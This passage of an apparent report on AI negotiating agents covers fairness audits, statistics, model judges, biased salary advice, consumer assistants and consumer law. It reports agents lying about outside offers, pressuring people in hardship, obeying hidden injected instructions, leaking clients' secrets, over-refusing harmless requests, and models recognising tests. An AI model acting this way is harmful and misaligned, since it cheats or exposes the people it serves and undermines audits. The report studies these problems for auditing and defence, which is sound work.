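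The auditor should calculate the surplus share twice, once for completed deals only and once with failed negotiations counted as zero. If only completed deals were counted, an agent that drives away half of the urgent tenants could look fair because of the leases it does sign.

A tester should separately count deals that are worse for the client than walking away. A tenant with a limit of $1,700 who signs at $1,750 has lost money by negotiating, but an average across deals might hide her loss. Bergemann and colleagues group such deals into five bands by the client's reservation price. This breakdown would reveal an agent that mostly fails clients with small budgets.

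The auditor finds false statements by comparing the agent's claims with the facts of the scenario. Human negotiators also lie, so they provide a useful baseline. In the house negotiations, o4-mini invented an outside offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

To test whether the agent applies pressure after a tenant discloses a hardship, the auditor needs to decide beforehand what counts as pressure. *EvoEmo* (2025) gives examples from seller agents optimized for payoff. One threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and another offered a good price only to "immediate decision-makers". She counts such messages after the tenant mentions Friday and from the same point in the matched conversation.

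The scenario should also specify whether the hardship is real. Liu and colleagues counted an agent's resistance to their begging seller as a strength. That makes sense if the begging is a tactic, but an auditor who scored an agent the same way when it dealt with a tenant in real trouble would reward it for exploiting her. A satisfaction survey can't replace any of these measures, since the people in Project Deal mostly didn't notice that weaker agents had got them worse deals.

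### How many negotiations are enough

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in surplus share, which would be $100 on the used car. If shares typically vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, the number of negotiations she needs in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25/5)² = 392

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. She therefore needs 784 negotiations to compare two groups. To detect a difference half as large, she would need four times as many.

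The standard deviation of 25 points may be too low. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had older models haggle over a surplus of 20 units, and the standard deviations ranged from 9.8 to 12.4 units, or 49 to 62 points. With that much variation, the auditor would need about 1,500 to 2,400 negotiations per group. But their figures combine twelve pairings of models, so results for a single agent probably vary less.

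Matching can reduce the number of tenants needed. If both tenants in a pair negotiate over the same apartment with the same limits, their results will tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation is 0.5, 196 pairs are enough.

Making multiple comparisons increases the required sample size further. Testing five traits on four measures takes 20 comparisons, and at the 5% level, an average of one would be a false alarm even if the agent treated everyone alike. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm near 5% requires a threshold of 0.25% for each comparison, which raises the sample size from 392 to about 745 per group. An auditor with a small budget might choose one main comparison in advance.

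Running one tenant's story 392 times mostly measures how the agent handles that story. It's better to spread the negotiations over many apartments, rents and writing styles. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites a method by Hartmann and colleagues that reached a target audit error with up to 40 times fewer queries than a standard sampling method.

A company that audits its own agent has an incentive to run too few negotiations, because a small test can miss a real gap and the company could then announce that it had found no significant difference. With 30 negotiations per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the gap would have to be about 18 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Publishing the range of gaps that fit the data would make it harder to mislead readers this way.

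Detecting rare lies also requires a large sample. If the auditor finds none in 392 negotiations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 renewals a year would lie to more than 700 tenants.

### Checking the model that scores honesty

Ordinary code can check whether a claimed minimum is true, but deciding whether it is misleading to call $1,950 "a fair rent" takes judgment. Reading thousands of transcripts also takes time, so researchers often use another model as the judge.

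Miceli-Barone and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to rate honesty from 0 to 4 in their grocery negotiations, and they checked its ratings in three ways.

Two models from other companies, Claude Fable 5 and GLM 5.2, first scored 640 of the trials with the same instructions. The judges disagreed most about where misleading ends and lying begins. GPT-5.2 called a seller an outright liar in only 3% of its ratings, compared with 13% for GLM and 25% for Fable. GPT-5.2 may also have favored copies of itself. It rated GPT-5.2 sellers 0.29 points more honest than Fable did, but was harsher than Fable on sellers from two other model families. For Claude Opus 4.7 sellers, GPT-5.2's ranking of the trials had no relation to the other judges' rankings, which agreed well with each other.

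GLM then scored all 11,760 trials behind the paper's results. Depending on the measure, it gave the same score as GPT-5.2 in 55% to 76% of cases and came within one point in at least 91%. The two judges ranked the 16 experiments by average honesty in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.979). The rescoring cost about $55, so cost is little reason for an auditor to rely on a single judge.

Finally, one of the researchers scored 20 trials without seeing the models' scores.

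| Judge | Same score as the person | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 88% |
| GLM 5.2 | 44% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 69% |

These rates probably understate normal agreement, since the researchers chose 15 of the 20 trials because the judges had disagreed on them. On average, the human rater was stricter than all three models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues acknowledge that ratings from one person, who also helped write the paper, are weak evidence for choosing a judge. Together, the three checks still support using model judges to compare large groups of negotiations, but they are also a good reason not to accuse an agent of lying because of one score.

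When an audit compares how an agent treats two groups of customers, a judge that is equally lenient with both does little harm to the comparison. A judge whose scores depend on the trait that separates the groups is a bigger problem. For instance, it might excuse a misleading answer because a tenant's halting English made her question unclear. The auditor can check for this by rewriting the tenant's messages in standard English, leaving the agent's replies unchanged, and having the judge score the transcript again.

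### Advice that changes with the person

No one appears to have published an audit like this of a company's live negotiating agent. Most of the evidence on group differences comes from studies of assistants giving advice, where the person who may lose out is the assistant's own user.

For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 salary questions to four models, changing only the job candidate's first name and pronouns. All four recommended lower salary targets for women. The gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among 25 terms a candidate could negotiate, the models ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, although no prompt mentioned children or family plans.

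Nobody in this study went on to negotiate, so it measures only the advice, not its effect on pay. But a candidate who opens with a lower number will probably end up with a lower salary. A woman who sees only her own answer also has no reason to suspect that a man would have got a different one.

Geiger and colleagues found a much smaller gender gap in 2024, averaging about $1,000, or 1% of salary. Salaries recommended by GPT-4o averaged about $30,000 more than those from one of the GPT-3.5 versions, a far larger difference. At the time, users who ran out of GPT-4o messages were switched to that older version, so a job seeker who reached the limit could be advised to ask for about $30,000 less.

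Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, tested nine models on salaries, raises, counteroffers and freelance prices in India's technology sector. They varied the person's caste, religion, region, gender, disability or type of settlement, and wrote every prompt in both English and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. For two otherwise identical people who get the answers a and b, they define the gap as

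|a − b| / ((a + b)/2)

If one member of a pair is told to ask for 900,000 rupees and the other for 1,100,000, the gap is 20%. The average gap across all pairs was 20.2%.

The formula behind that figure ignores direction, so erratic answers raise it as much as consistent bias does. It therefore doesn't show the penalty for belonging to any particular group. To address this, Nair and colleagues add a measure of whether the same groups consistently rank lowest and a count of the pairs that differ by more than 10%. Both would be useful in an audit of a negotiating agent.

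A company may not be able to remove such gaps by telling its model to be fair. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of how models judge résumés, researchers told the models to act as an experienced recruiter with fairness training. This changed the salary gap between men and women by $250 to $1,004 in nine of the 15 comparisons, and in some cases the gap grew.

Sinha and colleagues had four older models bargain with each other in 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In an ultimatum game, agents accepted 93% of proposals in English but 84% in Gujarati and 87% in Punjabi. When they haggled over a price, the split between buyer and seller didn't differ significantly between languages.

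This second result is only weakly reassuring. With about 360 price negotiations per language and shares that varied as much as they did, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. The observed difference between English and Hindi was 5.5 points in the seller's favor, which could be real or due to chance. Both agents also used the same language, so the experiment doesn't cover a customer who struggles in a language that the company's agent writes fluently.

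### Simulated customers and recognized tests

An audit with simulated tenants is reliable only if they behave like real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer service tasks and compared them with 31 models playing the same customers. On a 100-point index of similarity to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start, and changed course after the agent's mistakes instead of objecting.

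These were airline and retail tasks, and the effect on a price negotiation could be in either direction. A simulated tenant might politely accept a rent that would make a real tenant leave the chat. It might also bargain more clearly than a tired person typing on a phone.

Simulated customers may be least accurate for the people an audit most needs to cover. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that a retail agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Predictions based on simulated customers had an average error of 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for African American Vernacular English speakers. Changing which model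 played the customer moved the success rate by up to 9 points, more than the 5-point difference in the sample-size example. An auditor should therefore use several simulators and pay real people, including older people and people with limited English, to repeat some of the negotiations.

The agent's model may also recognize that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the classifier could tell which was which more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

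Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. None of this work involved bargaining, so an auditor should still check whether the agent's model can recognize the tests. One method, from *EvalDetectBench* (2026), is to show the model transcripts of tests and of real use and ask which is which. If the model can't tell the auditor's tenants from real ones, it is less likely to be behaving well only for the auditor.

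### Averages that hide the losers

If an agent takes an extra 60 points of the surplus from 5% of tenants and treats everyone else normally, its average share rises by only 3 points. An audit with 392 negotiations per group would probably miss that increase.

Car sales show that some people can pay far too much even when their group's average price looks normal. Ayres and Siegelman note that some dealerships may earn up to half of their profits from a tenth of sales. In 1996 the economist Pinelopi Goldberg found no significant difference in the average prices that white and minority households paid for new cars. But prices varied more among Black buyers, and those at the 90th percentile paid more than comparable white buyers.

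An audit should report both the average outcome and the outcomes of the worst-off tenants. For the property company, it could give the share of tenants who paid at least $200 above the going rent and describe what those tenants had in common. The worst-off 5% of a group of 392 is only about 20 people, so if they share a trait, such as a recent bereavement, the auditor should write new matched pairs with that trait and test it separately.

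### Logs, access and complaints

Someone outside the company can pose as a tenant and compare rents, but can't see the lowest rent the company would have accepted. She can therefore detect a difference between two tenants' rents, but can't calculate what share of the surplus each side got or prove that a claimed minimum was false.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) shows what better access allows. Its researchers obtained individual loan records from a large US online lender, including every variable in the lender's own risk model, so they could test whether loans to different groups were equally profitable, as they should be if the lender prices risk accurately. An auditor with similar access to the property company could compare how far each tenant's rent exceeded the company's minimum.

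She needs complete transcripts for that, including those of failed negotiations, along with the price limits, instructions and model version used in each. The records should also show what the agent knew about each tenant. If the agent asks for $1,950 when nobody has mentioned Friday in the chat, it may have read the lease's end date in the company's files.

The tester also needs a private copy of the agent to test with her own matched tenants, and permission to send some of them through the public channel without telling the company which ones. If the live agent treats them worse than the copy does, the copy isn't a fair sample of the product. Unless a law or contract requires this access, the company can refuse it.

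Live complaints can alert the auditor to problems she didn't think to simulate, especially if the company links each complaint to its transcript. But people who don't know they overpaid won't complain, so the auditor should also read a random sample of conversations that nobody complained about.

Those conversations may mention illnesses, debts and divorces, so the company has good reason to remove personal details before sharing them. But if it also removes ages and languages, the auditor can't tell which groups pay more. An independent body could hold the ages and languages separately and give the auditor only the comparisons between groups.

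## Assistants for the outmatched side

An audit can show that the property company's agent overcharges tired tenants, but it doesn't help a tenant who has to answer that agent tonight. She might do better with an assistant of her own. It could be an adviser that suggests replies for her to send or change, a coach that comments on replies she has written, or a delegate that writes and sends replies for her.

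### Adviser, coach or delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people try all three kinds of assistant. Groups of three played the chip-trading game from the earlier experiment by Qian and colleagues, in which people gain by swapping chips they value differently. Each group played once with each assistant, in random order. On every turn, a player could use the assistant or act alone, and the other players couldn't tell which. All three assistants ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions that made it a better trader than people. Groups of only these agents achieved 59.5% of the largest possible gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of unaided people.

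| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in the group's gain, as a share of the largest possible | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| Average joint gain from a trade proposed with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Average joint gain from a trade proposed without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The other 21% of participants would rather have played without AI. Those who preferred the adviser often mentioned control. Participants weren't told in the instructions that the AI traded better than people, so they had little reason to give up control.

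Only the delegate noticeably raised the group's gain, and this result is uncertain. With three assistants to compare, a difference this large could turn up by chance about one time in ten. The groups without AI also came from the earlier experiment, so the players with and without AI may have differed in other ways.

People often don't follow good suggestions. They asked the adviser for an offer on 55% of their turns, then changed about 29% of the offers it suggested, more often making the trade smaller than larger. The coach had even less influence. Only 31% of its users changed an offer after reading its comments, and people kept their original decision to accept or refuse a trade 96% of the time. People had 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the model, so someone with more time, such as a car buyer with a weekend to think, might make better use of advice.

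Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to the absence of this filtering, but their figures only partly support this. Trades proposed with the adviser's help were nearly as good as the delegate's, and players accepted almost as many of them (158 versus 160). Most of the difference came from trades that people proposed without AI, which were much better in the delegate games. The researchers acknowledge that the delegate's offers may have improved everyone else's, or that the better players may have chosen to trade without AI in those games.

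A larger gain for the group also doesn't mean a larger share for its weaker members. This game wasn't designed to have a weaker party, since all three players had the same assistant, and the extra gain came from finding swaps that suited both sides. In a bargain over the price of a car, the surplus is $2,000 whatever the price, so the total is the same whether a delegate saves the buyer $400 or costs her $400.

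In the delegate games, players who never let the delegate propose a trade earned slightly more than those who did. Zhu and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that the delegate didn't exploit people without one. But it also gives reason to doubt that a delegate like this would win much for an outmatched client. The researchers say someone still needs to check how evenly the gains were divided.

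Whether a delegate or an adviser is better probably depends on why the client is outmatched. Someone who gives in under pressure has the most to gain from a delegate, because the counterpart can't press her directly. Someone who can hear that a car's transmission sounds wrong should stay in the conversation and use an adviser. Zhu and colleagues also suggest a delegate that announces each move and waits briefly so the client can cancel it. This would give her back some control, but she would save little effort if she felt she had to check every move.

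### Learning the client's limit

Any of these assistants needs to know the worst price the client would accept and what else matters to her. A short interview is an imperfect way to find out. After such interviews, Anthropic's book-swapping agents matched only 61% of their clients' preferences. The client's limit can also change during the negotiation. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on refunds, medical bills, deposits and private sales, with a simulated client and a scripted counterpart. In 30% of the situations, the client tightened her limit on the third turn. Of the agreements reached after such a change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. Similarly, if a car buyer finds an equivalent car for $9,200 halfway through the haggling, her agent could still agree to pay $9,800.

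An assistant might also base its spending limit on the client's finances, such as an account balance. Zhu and colleagues warn in *The Automated but Risky Game* that this could cause users with more money to consistently overpay, because agents with larger budgets haggle less. A limit based on what similar cars cost would reduce this risk.

### Finding a price and checking claims

An assistant has to search widely and compare offers to find out what similar things cost. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to test how well agents do this. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for a restaurant or a contractor among as many as 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer who wanted a certain dish and live music, for example, gained nothing from an order that lacked either. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best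 possible result when the researchers gave them the three best matches, but did worse when they had to search for themselves.

When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed.

The agents also rarely waited for a second offer. They chose the first one to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. If car buyers' agents behaved like this, a dealer whose software offered a car for $9,700 within a second would beat one that took a minute to offer the same car for $9,200. Dealers would then have more reason to buy faster software than to lower their prices. A developer could prevent much of this by making the assistant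 collect several offers before accepting any.

These were 2025 models in an invented market, but newer models still have some of the same problems. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, tests how well agents arrange meetings and negotiate purchases for a user. It scores both the result and whether the agent acted competently. Frontier models usually completed the task but often got the user less than they could have.

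Checking a seller's claims is harder than comparing prices. Some businesses in Magentic Marketplace advertised awards they hadn't won, invented customer reviews, or warned of food poisoning at their competitors. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more money to businesses with fake awards and reviews. Instructions hidden in a business's description often led these two models and GPT-4o to send all their payments to that business.

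In Liu's negotiations, false deadlines and invented legal limits made almost no difference to the agents' success, but hidden instructions did. The models obeyed them in 5% to 57% of cases. One gave a company its client's passport number and home address because a message was presented as an automated compliance check. The agents could also be too trusting of an ordinary refusal. When a company falsely said its offer was final and there was nobody to appeal to, they took the matter higher only 56% of the time, although they always could have.

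### Keeping the limit secret and walking away

Knowing the worst deal a client would accept helps her assistant, but it helps the other side even more. The 17 models Liu tested revealed this limit in anywhere from 2% to 80% of their negotiations, depending on the model. Even the best model sometimes did so. In a dispute over an internet bill, it asked for a $165 credit but added that its client would file a complaint if she got less than $145. The company gave her $145.

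Liu tested the effect of such a sentence with a simple program that negotiated carefully and won 70% of the best achievable gain. When he added one sentence stating the client's limit, the gain fell to zero. This is the worst case, because the scripted counterpart always offered exactly the stated limit and then never changed its offer. Language models often fail to exploit such information, as the informed sellers in the grocery bargains failed to, but a firm could easily write a program that always does.

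Telling the assistant to be more discreet can make it less useful. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on keeping a client's secrets while still doing what the client asked. Nine managed both reasonably well. Three kept secrets mainly by refusing too much, even turning down harmless requests from their own clients. Adding a list of seven rules to the prompt reduced leaks but also increased refusals. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills by phone, but Liu found a similar problem. When he gave the rules to one of his models, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

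An assistant can also give the limit away without mentioning it. Suppose the car buyer's agent offers $8,000, then $9,000, then $9,500. Its second increase is half the size of its first. If a seller expects each increase to be r times the previous one, and the latest increase was d, the offers are heading for

latest offer + d × r / (1 − r)

With d = 500 and r = 0.5, that is $9,500 + $500, or $10,000, which is exactly the buyer's maximum.

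*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) proposes adding randomness to the offers, using a standard called differential privacy. For any two similar limits A and B, and any set of offer sequences, the agent must satisfy

P(offers | limit A) ≤ e^ε × P(offers | limit B) + δ

If ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, no sequence of offers can be more than about 11% likelier from a buyer with a limit of $10,000 than from one with a limit of $9,900, so the seller learns very little about which buyer she faces. The guarantee weakens as the limits get further apart, so she can still tell a buyer with a limit of $10,000 from one with a limit of $6,000.

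Finally, the assistant has to be willing to leave without a deal. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), language models ran a simulated online business for a year and haggled with its suppliers. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. This suggests that the agents seldom used the threat of going elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that they accepted bad deals, since most of the deals may have been worth making. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small models to represent a client and tries to correct habits such as preferring any agreement to none.

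Liu's test shows more clearly that an agent can reach an agreement and still fail its client. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach of the agent's duties, such as revealing a secret, going below the client's limit or skipping an approval she had asked for. Ordinary code can catch some of these breaches. When Liu added a check to one model to block unauthorized deals, it eliminated nearly all of them, but the check didn't read the agent's messages, so it couldn't stop the agent from revealing the client's limit.

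### Consumer assistants in late 2026

Millions of people now have an assistant that could bargain for them. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up within six weeks. OpenAI includes its agents, called Dots, in a paid subscription. Li and Shi also mention Google's "Ask for Me", which phones small businesses to ask about prices.

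NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes how Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, gave the AI agent Muse access to his email. It found that some shirts he had bought for about $70 were now on sale. When the store refused to match the lower price, Muse suggested how to ask for a one-time exception, and he got $54.11 back. Later he had it cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price on another by phone, which saved him about $500 a year.

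This is one satisfied customer's experience, so it is weak evidence of what most users save. But the assistant saved him money by noticing a chance to ask, asking again after a refusal and spending time on the phone. None of this takes brilliant bargaining, and current models can easily do it. Such help is less useful to a tenant who faces a close deadline and has nowhere else to go.

Users give up some privacy to get this help. Muse had to read Lindsey's email to find the shirts. He also connected his credit card, but not his bank account. Another user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission. The messages an assistant needs to help someone in a weak position may also reveal her debts and deadlines, and she has to trust the company behind the assistant never to let a seller benefit from that information.

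### When firms push back

Firms can also refuse to deal with assistants. Wells Fargo's terms now make customers who give an agent their login details solely responsible for what it does, and allow the bank to block agents. A bank has good security reasons for this, but a firm that makes money from customers who forget to cancel has a financial reason to block assistants that would cancel for them.

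*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates a car rental market in which language models play 200 renters and six firms. The contract included an optional extra of up to $12 that the renter had to cancel online. Without an assistant, renters canceled in time on only 36% of rentals, although they looked at contract terms on 83% of days. An assistant that only gave advice raised the cancellation rate to 93%, and one that could also cancel for them raised it to 97%. When a firm accepted cancellations only by phone, the rate with an assistant fell to 13%. An assistant that can make calls, as Muse can, might get around this obstacle, but firms could then introduce another.

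Advice worked almost as well as delegation here because the simulated renters usually followed a plan once they had approved it. The people in *Choose Your Agent* followed advice much less often, so the gap between advice and delegation is probably wider for real customers.

Firms can also respond by changing their prices. In the simulation, half of the renters got an assistant. Those renters would have saved $13.70 a day if the firms hadn't reacted. The firms lowered their fees but raised their daily rates, which cut the saving to $8.70. Of that, $3.70 came from making sure the renter booked a car and didn't have to pay for taxis, and the firms could do little to reduce this part.

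Higher daily rates could hurt people without an assistant, since they pay the new rate and may still forget to cancel the extra. Huang and Xiao found no clear sign of this. Unassisted renters spent about 38 cents more a day, with a margin of error of 94 cents. A simpler model without language models had predicted an extra $3.60 a day. In another version, where the firms depended heavily on fees and the renters didn't read the terms, people without an assistant paid $5.60 more. Real customers hardly ever read contract terms, so the reassuring result may not apply to them.

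### Who pays the assistant

How the company behind an assistant earns its money affects whose side the assistant takes. If the company gets a commission on the sale price, it earns more when the client pays more. Whether a fee based on savings is safer depends largely on how the company measures them. If it charges 20% of the difference between the seller's opening price and the final price, for example, a higher opening price raises the fee even when the final price stays the same.

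| | Opening price | Final price | Fee | Client's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seller | $12,000 | $9,400 | $520 | $9,920 |
| Second seller | $10,500 | $9,000 | $300 | $9,300 |

The company earns $220 more by sending its client to the first seller, which costs her $620 more. It would have a better incentive if it measured savings against what similar cars sell for.

A subscription avoids this conflict, but the people who most need help may not be able to afford one, or may have to settle for a weaker model that negotiates worse prices. Muse has a free version, but Meta earns most of its money from advertising. A free assistant could favor shops that pay to be recommended, and users might not notice, as most shoppers in the *Commercial Persuasion* experiment didn't. A consumer group or a tenants' union could offer an assistant without this conflict, but it would have to find the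 money to run it.

### A neutral intermediary after the deal

An information fiduciary works for both sides. It receives confidential information from each party and must not use it against the party who gave it. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested one with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business.

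In half of the experiment, the pairs kept the deal they had made. In the other half, after the buyer and seller had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each of them separately for three minutes. It then wrote a revised contract, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In nine of the other ten, only one person accepted.

The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed this kind of revision in 1985 and called it a post-settlement settlement. The idea depends on when people reveal their secrets. Suppose the car buyer needs a car by Monday. If the seller learns this during haggling, she can hold out for $9,900. Once they have a binding agreement at $9,400, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, because the price can't change unless the buyer agrees. If the seller turns out to want the car gone by the weekend, an earlier handover suits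 them both.

A procurement auction experiment that Yang and Nyarko cite shows how much the timing of a supplier's advice can matter. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer would like best, and in some cases it was also the cheapest for them. If they recommended it before the auction, competition could pass their savings on to the buyer. Only 42% of bidders did so, while 94% of winning suppliers recommended it afterwards.

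Earlier software for revising deals rarely succeeded. In one large study, 163 pairs had reached a deal that could have been better for both sides, but only 21 improved it. The software relied on preferences people had entered before negotiating, and pairs had to reopen the discussion themselves to change anything. GPT-4.1 instead asked people after the deal what they wanted and wrote the new contract for them, which probably explains much of its higher success rate.

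People who went through the revision rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't, and they considered the deal fairer. Some of this may come from the attention they received, since the other group had no interview, and from instructions that told them to expect improvements for both sides. The experiment did not measure how much the new terms were worth to them.

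### Why the revision leaves the split unequal

The revised contracts kept the same price for 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it for the other two. The new terms mostly covered when the buyer would pay, how the seller would transfer the domain and who would pay the fees. Few pairs had thought to include such terms themselves.

This is useful, but it doesn't help someone who has already agreed to a bad price. At $9,400, the car's seller has gained $1,400 and the buyer $600. If an earlier handover is worth another $100 to each, the seller has $1,500 and the buyer $700, so the gap is still $800. The buyer could catch up only if the revision created at least $800 of new value and all of it went to her. Either side can veto a revision and keep the original deal. That makes it safe for the buyer to talk about Monday, but the seller would also use her veto to refuse a simple price cut.

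An intermediary that set the price itself could do more about how the gains are split, but people would have less reason to be honest with it. Suppose it asked both parties for their limits and chose the midpoint. If the buyer would pay up to $10,000 and the seller would accept as little as $8,000, honest answers would lead to a price of $9,000. The buyer could lower the price to $8,500 by claiming a limit of $9,000. If the seller also exaggerated and claimed $9,200, they would lose a deal worth $2,000 to them in total.

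Disclosure after the deal is also less safe when the parties will bargain again. The buyer and seller of a car may never meet again, but the tenant has to renew her lease next year. Telling the intermediary that she has found a job nearby and wants to stay for years might get her a longer lease at the same rent. But if the property company can see the interview or guess from the new terms what she said, it might ask for more at the next renewal. A property company that offered its tenants such a service would therefore need to let somebody else run it and keep the records.

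## Legal protections for people facing a negotiating agent

Consumer law covers people even when they negotiate with a firm's agent without an assistant or a neutral intermediary. It mostly regulates how the firm got its price, and rarely the price itself.

### One repair, five versions

Suppose a woman's boiler fails in January. She opens a heating firm's website and, after ten minutes with its negotiating agent, agrees to pay 900 euros or dollars, depending on where she lives, for a repair. Other firms nearby charge about 500. Whether she can get any money back depends on what happened during the negotiation.

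| What the agent did | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a fault | Illegal | Illegal |
| Hid that it was an AI | Illegal unless obvious | Depends on the state |
| Raised the price because she was desperate | Illegal if her situation was grave enough to impair her judgment | Possibly illegal, but hard to prove |
| Set the price from her personal data | Legal if the firm tells her | Legal, though New York requires a notice |
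| Named a high price and held firm | Legal | Legal unless the price is extreme |

### What European law catches

Existing law most easily covers an agent that invents a fault. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, bans misleading claims, including those about the need for a repair, that lead consumers into purchases they would not otherwise make. A true statement also breaks the rule if its presentation deceives. A consumer harmed this way can seek compensation and, where appropriate, a lower price or an end to the contract.

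A bluff such as "we can't do it for less than 900" is harder to classify. The directive covers false information about a price or how the firm calculated it, but it is unclear whether that includes the firm's private minimum. The consumer also could not prove the bluff. However, courts and authorities can require the firm to back up its factual claims, which is easier for the firm to do if it has its agent's price limits on file.

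Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The exception is when this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Article 50 doesn't require providers to tell people that the AI is bargaining against them. Learning that they are dealing with an AI might even cost people money, because participants in Shen and Jin's studies adjusted their counteroffers less when they thought an algorithm had set the price.

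Suppose she writes that her 81-year-old mother is ill and the house is at nine degrees, and the agent raises its price from 600 to 900. Under the 2005 directive, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice. One factor is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". This is close to her case, but a firm could reply that she understood the price and simply needed the heating.

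Article 5 of the AI Act would protect the buyer less in this case than its wording suggests. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, and those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act's recitals include financial harm and harm that builds up over time, so the bans might cover an agent that overcharged thousands of poor households. An extra €400 for one boiler probably isn't significant harm, and having a sick parent in a cold house isn't clearly a social or economic situation. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but they don't compensate the buyer.

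If a firm uses a customer's address and past purchases to set her price, the Consumer Rights Directive requires it to tell her that it personalized the price by automated means. It does not have to tell her what anyone else paid. It is unclear whether the duty applies when an agent adjusts its offer in response to what a customer types while haggling, which the drafters probably didn't have in mind.

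In the last version, the agent honestly names a price of 900 and won't change it. European law offers very little protection here. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive doesn't let courts review whether a clearly stated price is too high for the service.

### Fourteen days to change her mind

A right of withdrawal would help her in all five versions, because she wouldn't have to prove anything about the conversation. European consumers can cancel most purchases made online, by phone or at the door within 14 days. They don't have to give the seller a reason, according to BEUC (2026), the umbrella group for European consumer organizations. Since June 2026, firms that sell through a website have also had to provide an online withdrawal function.

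Under the directive, a consumer who asks a firm to start at once and then withdraws pays for the work already done. If the total price was excessive, that payment is based on market value. For example, if the agreed price is €900 for a repair that other firms sell for €500, a consumer who withdraws when half the work is done would owe €250 instead of €450.

But the right to cancel doesn't apply when a consumer has specifically asked a trader to visit for urgent repairs. This is reasonable, because few plumbers would come out on a Sunday if the customer could cancel after they left. The exception also removes protection from people who have no time to compare prices. They can cancel only extra work or parts that the technician sells them during the visit, other than the replacement parts the repair needs.

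European rules on online orders may also release the consumer from the contract. Traders must make sure that an online customer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, and the label on any order button must make that obligation clear. A consumer isn't bound by an order that doesn't meet these requirements, so a firm takes a risk if its agent treats "ok, fine" in a chat as a signed contract. DECO (2025), a Portuguese consumer group, argues that people too often don't realize a chatbot has formed a contract with them, and wants consent mechanisms designed for such conversations.

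These protections cover only consumers. A small supplier bargaining with a large retailer's agent has much less protection, although a 2019 directive bars larger buyers of perishable food from taking more than 30 days to pay smaller suppliers. With those suppliers, an agent can't negotiate the longer payment terms that Pactum advertises to buyers.

### The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal

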